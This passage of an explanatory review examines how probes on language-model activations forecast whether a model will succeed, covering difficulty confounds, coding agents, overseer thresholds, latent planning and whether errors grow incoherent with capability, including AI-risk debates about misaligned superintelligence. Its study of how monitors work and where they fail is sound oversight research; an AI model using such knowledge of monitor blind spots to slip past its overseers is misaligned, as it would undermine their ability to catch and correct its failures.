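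Neither method transferred to the school-level word problems in GSM8K. The direction's AUROC there ranged from 0.50 to 0.60, and the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, had the lowest score. Training on about 2,560 trivia questions was enough to match the results from the full training set on other datasets, but on GSM8K the scores stayed near chance at every training set size.

Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models represent factual and arithmetic correctness separately. However, the trivia direction transferred well to simple arithmetic, such as "What is 5 plus 2?", so the more important difference may be that the word problems take several steps. Directions trained on each dataset's own questions did reasonably well on that dataset, so success on GSM8K was predictable, but not from the trivia direction.

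The direction may represent something like confidence. Some models replied "I don't know" to some questions even though the prompt asked for an answer, and these questions scored lower than the ones they guessed wrong. Mistral 7B's highest-scoring right answers included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of its highest-scoring wrong answers was 1892 for A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882. Milne is also very well known, so the score may reflect familiarity with the person more than knowledge of the date.

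### Difficulty for people and for models

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* distinguishes how difficult a problem is for people from how difficult it is for the model. It uses about 4,000 problems from the AMC, a school mathematics competition, with difficulty ratings based on students' results. The researchers trained one linear probe to predict this rating and another to predict the model's success rate, both from activations at the end of the prompt. They also trained predictors of both measures using only the words of the problem, with more weight on distinctive words.

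The table shows how well each prediction matched the true order of the problems. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship:

| Model | Student difficulty, from activations | Student difficulty, from words | Model's success, from activations | Model's success, from words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
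| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

It was easier to decode how hard students would find a problem than how well the model would do on it, and the difference grew as GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer. This growth may come partly from the labels, because at high effort the model gets more problems right on all five attempts, and these problems can't be ranked against each other.

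A problem that is hard for students is not necessarily hard for the model. At every level of effort, the probe trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the students' ratings did. GPT-OSS-20B also wrote longer reasoning on problems that students found hard, even when it could solve them reliably, so long reasoning often doesn't mean the model will fail.

### Does more reasoning make success harder to predict?

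In the study's best-known result, raising GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success rate from 86.6% to 92.0% but lowered the linear probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. The study counted the model as successful when the most common of its five answers was right. A non-linear probe recovered much of the loss, with an AUROC of 0.76 at high effort. The researchers conclude that longer reasoning leaves the signal in the activations but makes it harder for a linear probe to extract.

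The separate results for each test set make this conclusion less certain. The two success rates are for a single benchmark, MATH, while each AUROC is an average over three:

| Test set | Questions | Success, low → high | Linear probe, low → high | Non-linear probe, low → high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 86.6% → 92.0% | 0.848 → 0.855 | 0.831 → 0.823 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 90.0% → 94.4% | 0.767 → 0.680 | 0.763 → 0.610 |
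| AIME 2025 | 30 | 40.0% → 93.3% | 0.731 → 0.375 | 0.769 → 0.858 |

About four fifths of the fall in the linear probe's average comes from AIME 2025, a set of 30 hard competition problems. At high effort the model failed only two of them, so the AUROC depends entirely on where the probe ranked those two. The non-linear probe's advantage also comes from AIME 2025, and it did worse than the linear probe on both of the larger sets. On MATH, the only benchmark the success figures apply to, the linear probe's AUROC did not fall.

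The AMC problems give better evidence that prediction can become harder with more reasoning effort. On 2,975 of them, GPT-OSS-20B's success rate rose from 60% to 84% as effort increased, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.69. This may be because longer reasoning lets the model solve many of the problems that look hard from the start, so the remaining failures depend less on how the problem looks. MATH shows no such decline, so the effect evidently depends on the problems.

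### Choosing a model for each question

An imperfect forecast can still save money. The researchers used their probes to send each question to one of five options: two 7-billion-parameter models, and GPT-OSS-20B at each of its three levels of effort. Each option i had its own probe, which gave a predicted chance of success p(i). With c(i) as the option's average cost, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the system chose the option with the largest value of

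p(i) − λ × c(i)

A larger λ puts more weight on cost. On MATH, this method matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at high effort and cut the cost of running the test set by about 70%, from $40.00 to $12.56.

Most of that saving was available without probes. Using GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort for every question cost $11.78 and got 91.4% right. The probes helped most clearly when the researchers ignored cost. The system then reached 93.1% for about $26, which was more accurate and cheaper than using high effort for every question. With perfect knowledge of which options would succeed, it could have reached 95.7% for about $6, so the probes captured some useful differences between the models but missed many others.

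### Code that the model has not written

The highest scores come from programming. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, the probe predicted whether Qwen3-4B's first attempt at each of 444 LiveCodeBench tasks would pass the tests. Its AUROC averaged 0.88 over 50 random splits of the tasks into training and test sets. Prompt length alone gave 0.66, and correcting the activations for length lowered the probe's score only to 0.84.

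This rules out prompt length as the main explanation, but not difficulty. The benchmark mixes easy, medium and hard tasks, and the model solved 40% of them at the first attempt. Suppose there were equal numbers of each, and the model solved 80% of the easy tasks, 35% of the medium ones and 5% of the hard ones, which also averages 40%. Difficulty level alone would then predict success with an AUROC of about 0.85. These rates are invented, but they show that a score like the probe's does not require any information about the code the model will write.

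Qwen3-4B also seems to have failed consistently on the same tasks. When its first attempt failed, the model got up to four more, each with its previous code and the resulting error in the prompt. It recovered on only 20 of 266 tasks. If a model fails the same tasks almost every time, a probe doesn't need to predict a particular bug to predict failure.

The words of the prompt alone can also predict success well. In the programming experiments in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.91 whether at least one of five programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-3B would pass. The predictor that used only the words of the task reached 0.86.

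### Topic, familiarity and difficulty

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) measures how much of a correctness probe's success comes from the question alone. The researchers used a text model with only 22.7 million parameters to turn each question into a list of numbers, then trained a classifier on those numbers to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. The small model contains very little knowledge and has no access to Llama's activations, yet the classifier's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets of factual questions.

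One reason is that a model's accuracy varies by subject, as in the earlier example of anatomy and pharmacology. To remove this shortcut, Seo and colleagues split the ParaRel dataset so that the training and test questions covered different subjects. The small text model's AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.58, and that of a probe on Llama's activations fell from 0.89 to 0.70. The probe had therefore relied heavily on the subject too, but its lead over the text model grew from 0.06 to 0.12, which is evidence that the activations also contain information specific to Llama.

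That lead could still come from Llama understanding questions better than a tiny text model does. A fairer comparison uses another language model of similar size. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and trained probes on one model's activations to predict whether a different model would answer correctly. On complete test sets, these probes generally did about as well as probes on the answering model's own activations.

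Similar models tend to succeed on the same questions. Any two of these three models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A probe that predicts whether Llama will succeed therefore also predicts Qwen's success well. To remove this overlap, the researchers tested the already trained probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

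On these questions, probes on a model's own activations had a small advantage for facts, with an AUROC typically 0.015 to 0.034 higher when averaged over layers, but no advantage for mathematics. The test puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage, because anything it has learned about its own model's success now makes its predictions worse. But this disadvantage arises only if activations contain information specific to one model's success, so the factual result is still evidence that they do. For mathematics, whatever the probes detected seems to have been equally present in other models' activations.

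Ashuach and colleagues also reduced the questions to their names and nouns. The probes kept much of their accuracy on the factual datasets and on MATH, which suggests that they detect the model's familiarity with the concepts. They did not keep much of their accuracy on GSM8K, where the structure of the problem matters more.

Familiarity is a poor predictor of success when a model confidently recalls something false. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that activations mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge, not whether the answer is true. False answers are easiest to detect when they have little connection to the question, and much harder to detect when they come from the same recall process as correct answers. Errors of the second kind are more common on well-known topics. Mistral's answer about A. A. Milne looks like one of them.

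A probe that relies on topic, difficulty or familiarity can still be useful, for example to decide which answers a person should check first. It would be much less useful for spotting a dropped carry in a routine calculation, because nothing in the question would distinguish that run from a correct one.

### Parts of the solution and success

In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) compared probes that predicted parts of the correct solution with probes that predicted whether the model would find it, using the same activations for both. The puzzles were made of cards, each showing an item's cost, weight, colour, type and compatible items. In puzzles with four or more cards, the model had to choose the only set of three items that met a list of requirements.

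Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that accepts images as well as text, could report every fact correctly for 90.5% of the eight-card puzzles but solved only 5.75% of them, so reading the cards was not the main difficulty.

The researchers trained their probes on activations from the last token of the prompt, in four Qwen and Gemma models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. On puzzles with eight items, probes that predicted whether a given item belonged to the solution had average AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.75. Probes that predicted whether the model's answer would be right scored between 0.52 and 0.61. Both ranges cover puzzles shown as images and as text.

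Both readings were better on smaller puzzles. Averaging the published scores for Gemma-3-12B on text puzzles gives these figures:

| Items | Puzzles solved | AUROC for items in the solution | AUROC for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61% | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 18% | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 10% | 0.74 | 0.55 |

The researchers were right to test each puzzle size separately. Gemma-3-12B solved every two-item text puzzle, so if all the sizes had been pooled, the number of items alone could have predicted its success with an AUROC of about 0.89.

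Even the score of 0.88 for four items may be due in large part to difficulty. The researchers generated these puzzles with four different settings, and Gemma-3-12B's success rate ranged from 15% to 90% depending on the setting. Predicting success from the setting alone would have given an AUROC of about 0.83.

The comparison between the two kinds of probe is not entirely fair, because the success probes had few positive examples to learn from. The models solved only 23 to 77 of the 400 eight-item puzzles, depending on the model and format, while each item belonged to the solution in at least a third of the puzzles. The success probes might have done better with more data.

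The solution probes also do not identify the model's intended choice, because their labels come from the correct solution and the model chose something else on most eight-item puzzles. They do not show that the model had found the whole solution either, since some items were much easier to decode than others. For Gemma-3-12B on eight-item text puzzles, the AUROC was 0.95 for the first item and 0.60 for the sixth.

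## Predicting success while the model is working

A forecast made from the prompt has to allow for mistakes the model has not made yet. Once the model is working, some of those mistakes are already in the past and may show up in its activations or text.

Suppose a task takes 69 steps, and the model gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake. About half its runs succeed. If nothing distinguishes the runs at the start, no forecast made then can have an AUROC above 0.5. After 35 steps, about 30% of the runs contain an error and will fail, while the rest have a 71% chance of success. A monitor that perfectly identified the runs already containing an error would have an AUROC of about 0.80. It could not do better because two in five failures come from errors in steps the model has not taken yet.

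A real probe might also reach 0.80 halfway through a task without detecting any errors, simply because it recognises hard questions.

### Two answers to the same question

To rule this out, researchers can sample several answers to each question and pair a correct one with an incorrect one. Both answers come from the same prompt, so the difficulty is the same for both. The measure is then

within-question accuracy = (pairs where the correct answer scores higher + half the ties) / all pairs

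Any predictor that uses only the prompt gives both answers the same score, so it gets exactly 50%. Even the perfect estimate of expected success from the earlier example, which had an AUROC of 0.74 across 200 questions, would get 50% on this test.

The test only works on questions the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, so there may be few pairs of answers to compare. It also can't show that a signal exists only in the activations, because the two answers differ in their text too.

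### The first 48 tokens of a logic problem

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Jan Kirin applied this test to Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters. It runs the same 48 layers four times for every token, so a probe can read each layer at four stages of the calculation. Each question gave a few facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The model answered every question four times.

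The experiment had to cut each response before the model stated an answer. In an earlier version, Kirin cut each response at its final-answer line, but an audit found that the model had already stated the correct conclusion by then in 56% of responses. A probe on that text could have been checking a stated answer instead of predicting success. The new version cut every response after a fixed number of tokens and excluded those in which the model had already stated an answer. The main cut was at 48 tokens, the longest at which the model had not yet stated an answer in at least three quarters of the training responses.

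On the first 599 questions, as mentioned earlier, the probe had an AUROC of about 0.76 and token confidence had 0.52. Token confidence is based on the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. But the model fails more often on longer proofs, and predicting from only the lengths of the proof and the prompt gave an AUROC of 0.686.

Kirin therefore generated 1,164 new questions from the two hardest levels and fixed the analysis in advance. This time the baseline included six facts about each question, such as the length of the proof and the number of rules. It even included the correct option, information a real monitor would not have. The baseline's AUROC was 0.681, the probe's was 0.683, and the two together reached 0.734. The gain of 0.053 over the baseline had a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109, so the probe may have added nothing.

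The within-question result was clearer. The probe gave the correct answer the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs, with an interval from 64% to 83%, while the baseline managed 52%. The table shows how the results varied with the number of tokens:

| Tokens of reasoning | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 | 96 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set: AUROC gain over token confidence | 0.201 | 0.253 | 0.243 | 0.192 | 0.156 | 0.126 |
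| Second set: AUROC gain over confidence and question features | 0.018 | 0.027 | 0.053 | 0.052 | 0.038 | 0.093 |
| Second set: within-question accuracy | 63% | 71% | 74% | 71% | 68% | 61% |

The probe's within-question accuracy doesn't rise as the model writes more, as it should if the probe were detecting errors as they accumulated. However, there are too few pairs to say much about the differences between columns, and longer cuts leave out more of the responses.

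In most of the 237 pairs in the second set, the incorrect answer came earlier in the response than the correct one. The probe ranked 76% of these pairs correctly, compared with 52% of the others. The first 48 tokens may therefore show that the model is heading for a hasty answer, but not which logical step will go wrong. The haste is also visible in the text, since a simple classifier based on words and word fragments ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly, about the same as the probe.

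The result has not yet been replicated elsewhere. The probe correctly ranked 53% of 253 pairs on GSM8K word problems and 57% of 102 on a sibling model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, neither of which is distinguishable from chance. Still, the logic problems provide some evidence that a forecast can improve once the model has started working. When Kirin added the activations from the end of the prompt to the baseline, the first 48 tokens still raised the AUROC by 0.049, with the lower end of the interval just above zero.

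### Coding agents and the programs they have yet to write

Coding agents work for much longer, and tests can check their programs after every edit. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded 22,714 runs by two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, on 1,231 tasks from real software projects. Half the runs took more than 52 steps.

The researchers checked four properties of each version of the program: whether it parsed or compiled, whether it passed all the tests, whether it failed fewer tests than at the start, and whether it broke a test that had passed before. They trained logistic regressions to predict these properties from the activations. The AUROC for passing all the tests reached 0.83 with Qwen and 0.73 with Laguna. For breaking a test, it reached 0.75 with Laguna on SWE-Bench Pro, the harder benchmark. The regressions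 could also predict whether a version parsed or compiled on SWE-Bench Pro, with an AUROC of up to 0.78, but could hardly do so on SWE-bench Verified, where over 92% of versions parsed correctly.

The same probes had an AUROC of 0.50 after training on shuffled labels, which shows that they weren't just memorising. They could still be relying on simpler signals, such as how far the agent has got. These tasks begin with failing tests, so no program passes them all until the agent has edited it. Suppose an agent makes one edit halfway through every run, and half of those edits fix the bug. A probe that detected only whether the edit had happened would have an AUROC of 0.83 for predicting whether the current program passes. Agents also run tests and read the results, so the outcome may already be in the text.

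Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict the state of the program a given number of steps later. The approximate AUROCs for passing all the tests, with Laguna, were these:

| Steps ahead | 0 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The researchers conclude that the agent represents programs it has not yet written, up to about 25 steps ahead. The forecasts are above chance, but this could be because the median run contained only two edits, so the program was often unchanged 25 steps later. Task difficulty could explain why the scores then level off instead of falling to 0.50, because a hard task is equally hard at every step. The researchers collected up to ten runs per task, so comparing runs of the same task could test this.

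The probes for passing tests and for failing fewer tests worked on the other benchmark without retraining, with AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.78. They had therefore learned more than patterns specific to one benchmark, but they could be detecting difficulty or progress, which could also transfer, rather than predicting success.

### Do activations contain more than the output?

A probe is much more valuable if it can find errors that the model's output doesn't reveal. Researchers disagree about how often probes do this.

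Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Correctness Is a Direction* that models' activations contain more information about correctness than their outputs reflect. For each of fifty multiple-choice questions, they subtracted the average activations for the wrong answers from those for the right answer, then averaged the differences to get a direction. To answer a new question, they picked the option whose activations pointed furthest along that direction. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this raised Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy from 48% to 80%.

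The 48% baseline is weak because it scored each option separately, by the probability the model gave its wording, so the model never compared the options. Even against this baseline, the benefit depended on the task. The largest gains, of 38 to 52 points, came on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A direction fitted to that set might detect how its true answers tend to be phrased. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most natural continuation of a passage, a direction fitted to the task raised accuracy by about 6 points for a small Qwen model but lowered it by 5 for a small Gemma model and 16 for a small Llama model.

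The direction fitted to science questions also failed on answers that a model wrote itself. When Armstrong and colleagues used it to choose among five such answers to trivia questions, accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for taking the model's most probable answer. A perfect choice would have given 46.7%.

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on model activations to predict whether a proposed answer to a planning question was valid. They also asked the model to judge the same answer. The probe was right 66% of the time and the model 50%, averaged over Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. In 32% of cases the probe was right and the model was wrong, which they call an "externalization failure".

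The share of cases in which the probe was right and the model wrong gives no reason to think that, as the term suggests, the model reached the right verdict internally in those cases and failed to express it. That share is almost exactly what we would expect if the probe's errors were unrelated to the model's (0.66 × 0.50 = 33%).

The models can also do better than 50%. On yes-or-no questions in the same study, answered with written reasoning, they were 77% accurate on whether a fact could become true and 78% accurate on which facts must become true in every valid plan. The probe was 71% and about 58% accurate on those two tasks. The comparison is rough because the yes-or-no questions differed from the judgements in the probe experiment, but it suggests that the models' judgements in that experiment were a weak baseline.

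Some of the disagreement may therefore come from how researchers obtain the model's answer. Labels matter too, because a probe learns from examples marked right or wrong, and the model usually gets no such training. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a linear model trained on activations and a few dozen true values often estimated economic statistics better than the text output did. The true values could have taught it to convert vague information into accurate numbers. That can't be the whole explanation, because the method also beat the text output on statistics without labels, by transferring what it had learned from other statistics.

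When a monitor can read both a model's output and its activations, the useful measure is how much the activations improve prediction over the output alone. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured this for a Qwen and a Llama model. On multiple-choice questions, adding activations raised the AUROC by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a knowledge base, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004, but the output baseline was already almost perfect. All four gains were statistically distinguishable from zero.

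*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations improved predictions of correctness over prompt features by at most three percentage points, which was within the noise. According to the paper, correctness depends on facts outside the model, while refusing a question is the model's own decision and so must appear in its activations.

### Code-correctness signals under different prompts and data

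An overseer also needs a probe that keeps working when conditions change. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tested this on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, across 576 combinations of model, prompt, position, training data and other choices. They used each probe to pick the correct program from four finished candidates, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

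Where the researchers read the activations made a large difference, but the best choice depended on the benchmark. These are the ranges over the four models for a simple difference of averages and a plain prompt:

| Activations used | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the program | 71–77% | 50–64% |
| Last token only | 48–54% | 65–75% |

The prompt also affected the scores. On BigCodeBench, the researchers fitted last-token directions with a prompt that told the model to consider how correct the code was. These directions scored 63% to 69% when the test prompt did the same, but 37% to 55% when it showed only the task and the code.

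Changing the training data could eliminate the signal. Averaged over all the other choices, directions scored 52% on BigCodeBench when fitted to its own tasks, 35% when fitted to a different benchmark, and 22% when fitted to tasks written by a language model. On HumanEval, the same changes lowered the average only from 50% to 43% and 42%, respectively.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tried to isolate the signal by inserting a single bug into correct programs, such as changing a plus sign to a minus. This is close to a pure execution error because the rest of the program stays the same. On BigCodeBench, directions fitted to these pairs distinguished the correct program from its altered copy 83% of the time. But when used to choose among the benchmark's ordinary candidates, they scored 20%, compared with 57% for directions fitted to realistic failures. The gap was much smaller on HumanEval, where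 the directions fitted to inserted bugs scored 48% and those fitted to realistic failures scored 53%. A high score on inserted bugs is therefore weak evidence that a probe will detect the mistakes models make in practice.

### What an overseer can do with the score

When a probe predicts failure, an overseer could stop the run, start another attempt, or send the work to a reviewer. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many would-be successes the probe flags, and the AUROC alone doesn't give that number.

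Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs fail, and a probe predicts failure with an AUROC of 0.8. If the scores of the successes and the failures follow bell curves of equal width, the overseer can choose among thresholds like these:

| Failures caught | False alarms | Share of flagged runs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 51% |
| 50 | 105 | 32% |
| 80 | 327 | 20% |
| 90 | 483 | 16% |

To catch 80 of the 100 failures, the overseer has to flag 407 runs, four out of five of which would have succeeded. Another probe with the same AUROC could produce very different numbers. The perfect error detector in the 69-step example also had an AUROC of 0.80, but it would catch about 59% of failures with no false alarms.

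Human review can tolerate many false alarms. At the threshold in the second row, a reviewer checks 155 runs and finds 50 failures, while 155 runs picked at random would contain about 16. Stopping the flagged runs is harder to justify, because about two-thirds of them would have succeeded.

The benefit of another attempt depends on why the model fails. Suppose the overseer reruns the same 155 tasks, of which 105 had succeeded. If failures are random and every attempt has a 90% chance of success, about 140 of the reruns will succeed, raising overall success from 90% to about 93%. If the model always fails the same tasks, the same 105 will succeed and overall success will stay at 90%. Within-question accuracy therefore matters in practice, because a probe that detects only difficulty will mostly choose tasks that the model fails again.

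Ouro's probes had some of these uses. Kirin used a probe that read the reasoning up to the final-answer line to choose which 70% of answers to accept. Of those, 92.6% were correct, compared with 88.4% when the choice depended only on features such as length and confidence. The early probe, which read 48 tokens, is available sooner, but it added nothing measurable to a baseline that could use how well the model's four finished answers agreed. In a related test, the model started six answers, and a probe kept the two most promising after 80 tokens and chose between them at the end. This solved 45.6% of questions, compared with 40.6% when the probe chose among three finished answers, but the difference could be due to chance, and the method used slightly more tokens.

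An overseer might also try to correct a run that seems likely to fail. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) tested this on mathematics problems with Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3. At intervals, the model wrote several questions about its unfinished solution, and a probe used the model's activations before and after each question to predict whether the solution would succeed. If any prediction was low enough, a second model, usually a copy of the first, answered the most promising question, and the first model rewrote its latest step.

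The probe's predictions matched actual success rates reasonably well, but the interventions were as likely to break a correct solution as to fix a wrong one. In one version of the method, without extended reasoning, accuracy on competition problems went from 88.5% to 89.1% for the largest Qwen model and from 86.6% to 85.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model. Both changes are well within the margin of error. Luo and colleagues also found that success depended heavily on how consistent the model's answers were before the intervention.

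## Systematic and random errors in more capable models

Larger models make fewer mistakes, and there is some evidence that they also plan more, so their plans may be easier to find. But knowing a model's plan can help predict its remaining mistakes only if the plan causes them. A model that makes a different mistake on every run may have had the same plan each time.

### The right number with the wrong verb

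*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* follows the development of planning in one family of models, Qwen-3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Its definition of planning resembles the one Nainani and colleagues used for code. A model is planning for a later word if it has an internal representation of that word which meets two conditions:

1. The representation causes the model to write the word, and not merely as the very next token (forward planning).
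2. It also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning).

For example, a model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the next word would be "is" whatever the capital, so the model has probably not planned backward.

The main tests use short sentences in which a small word has to agree with a later one:

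| What the sentence describes | Later word | Choice the model must make first | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person whose job is financial record-keeping | accountant | "a" or "an" | an |
| A group of five dogs, four of which leave | 1 | "is" or "are" | is |
| In Spanish, a sea creature with eight tentacles | pulpo (octopus) | "el" or "la" | el |

The two smallest models always wrote "a", which is the more common article. The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and the mid-sized models fell in between. In Spanish, even the largest model wrote "la" in fewer than 60% of the cases that needed it, and the researchers found few signs of planning.

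The small models could do the subtraction, since every model gave the right number of dogs when the researchers supplied the correct verb. When the smallest models chose the verb themselves, they wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog". They got the number right but had not used it to choose the verb.

Planning ability also affected what the models did after a mistake. When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, the small models still gave the right number, but the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models often gave a wrong number that fit the verb, such as "1" after "is".

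To look for plans inside the models, the researchers used transcoders, which extract features much as the sparse autoencoders in Nainani and colleagues' study do. Suppressing the features for "accountant" made the models less likely to write "an". Models that had failed to write "an" became much more likely to write it when the researchers multiplied those features by five, even at 4 and 8 billion parameters, while boosting random features did not help. The mid-sized models therefore had parts of the mechanism but didn't always use them. Far fewer planning features were active when they failed to write "an" than when they succeeded. The 14-billion-parameter model had many active whether it succeeded or failed, so on this task, finding a plan would be a weaker sign of success in the largest model than in the mid-sized ones.

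The same models planned very little over longer distances. When writing the second line of a couplet, they usually looked back for the rhyme only near the end. This fits Ma and Rui's finding that Qwen3-32B takes the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line. Steering the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models towards a new rhyme worked about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to the rhyme suited it no better than the original words did.

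The study also repeated Dong and colleagues' experiment on story animals, then replaced all the activations at the end of the prompt with activations from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to the new animal in less than 10% of cases, so most of what the probes decoded was probably not a plan.

Planning may appear late because a model in pretraining always continues from correct text. Even if it would have written "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* suggests that reinforcement learning on a model's own output could create more pressure to plan, because the model then has to continue from what it wrote earlier. Newer models have had much more of this training, and these experiments don't show how far ahead those models plan.

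### Bias and variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is 0. One model always answers 3. Another answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 9, but the first model is wrong in the same way every time, while the second model's errors average to zero.

Statisticians separate these two kinds of error with the bias-variance decomposition. If f is the model's answer, which can change from run to run, m is its average answer and y is the right one, then

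E[(f − y)²] = (m − y)² + E[(f − m)²]

error = bias² + variance

This follows from squaring f − y = (f − m) + (m − y) and averaging. The cross term, 2(m − y)(f − m), averages to zero because m is the average of the model's answers f.

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. For a set of questions, it is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors:

| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
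|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 or −3, equally often | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 or 0, equally often | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The model in the last row makes the same mistake every time it is wrong. Its error-incoherence is still 0.5, because variance includes the difference between its right and wrong answers.

This matters even more for work that either passes or fails. If a program passes a test with probability p, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). The error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which equals p, the success rate. A model that passes a test in 90% of its attempts therefore scores 0.9, even if the same bug causes every failure.

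### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Debates about AI risk have already considered how these shares change as AI improves. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued in a blog post that people who worry about a superintelligent AI pursuing the wrong goal assume that it will be extremely coherent. Humans are intelligent, but their behaviour is often a "hot mess" of conflicting aims. In a small survey accompanying the argument, one group of people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

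Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, set out to measure this in AI models in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question:

| Task | What they measured |
|---|---|
| Science and general-knowledge questions (GPQA, MMLU) | Probability given to each option, or the option chosen |
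| Software repairs (SWE-bench) | Which tests the program passed |
| Multiple-choice questions about AI safety, such as being shut down | Agreement with the desired answer |
| Open-ended versions of the safety questions | Variation in the meaning of the answers |

For the science and general-knowledge questions, their main measure uses cross-entropy instead of squared error. Cross-entropy penalises a model more heavily the less probability it gives to the correct option. Other versions of the measure gave similar results. For the open-ended questions, they could measure only variance, because these questions had no single correct answer from which to calculate bias.

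In all these settings, errors were generally less consistent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Qwen3 models of different sizes had almost the same error-incoherence at a given reasoning length, although the larger ones were more accurate.

Models reason for longer on hard questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were much less consistent. This rules out differences in difficulty between questions as the explanation, but doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency. On some questions, a short argument may support only one or two of the options, while a long one can support any of them. Becoming confused on an attempt may also make a model write more.

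By contrast, larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because they gave the models more chances to correct themselves. The drop in probe accuracy when GPT-OSS-20B reasoned with more effort is therefore not good evidence that extra effort makes errors more random.

Averaging several attempts reduced error-incoherence more reliably. Averaging E independent attempts cuts variance to 1/E and leaves bias unchanged. If a model's error is half bias and half variance, variance makes up only about 9% of the error that remains after averaging ten attempts. The researchers confirmed the pattern with o4-mini on GPQA, averaging up to 32 attempts. But averaging is often impossible for an agent whose actions can't be undone.

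### Did larger models become more consistent?

To study size, Hägele and colleagues grouped questions by how long a reference model took to answer them, then compared models from the same family. Larger models made fewer errors overall, but the make-up of those errors changed differently in each setting:

| Setting | Error-incoherence as models grow |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, easy questions | Falls |
| Qwen3, hardest questions | Stays flat or rises, with a noisy trend |
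| Gemma 3, hardest questions | Tends to rise |
| Llama 3, hardest MMLU questions | Does not rise |
| Small models trained to imitate an optimiser | Rises |

On the hardest questions for Qwen3, variance fell more slowly than bias as the models grew. The larger models were more accurate, but variance made up a larger share of their remaining error.

The last row of the table comes from a synthetic experiment in which Hägele and colleagues trained transformers with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Each model then produced its own series of steps from 4,096 starting points. Bias fell much faster than variance as the models grew. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

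However, these models always chose the most probable token, so repeating a run from the same starting point would give the same result. The variance came from the different starting points. Suppose the lowest point is at 0 and a model starts from either 10 or −10. If it always stops 3 short, it ends at 3 or −3. The measure would count all the error as variance, although the model made the same mistake both times. The experiment may therefore count some systematic failures as random.

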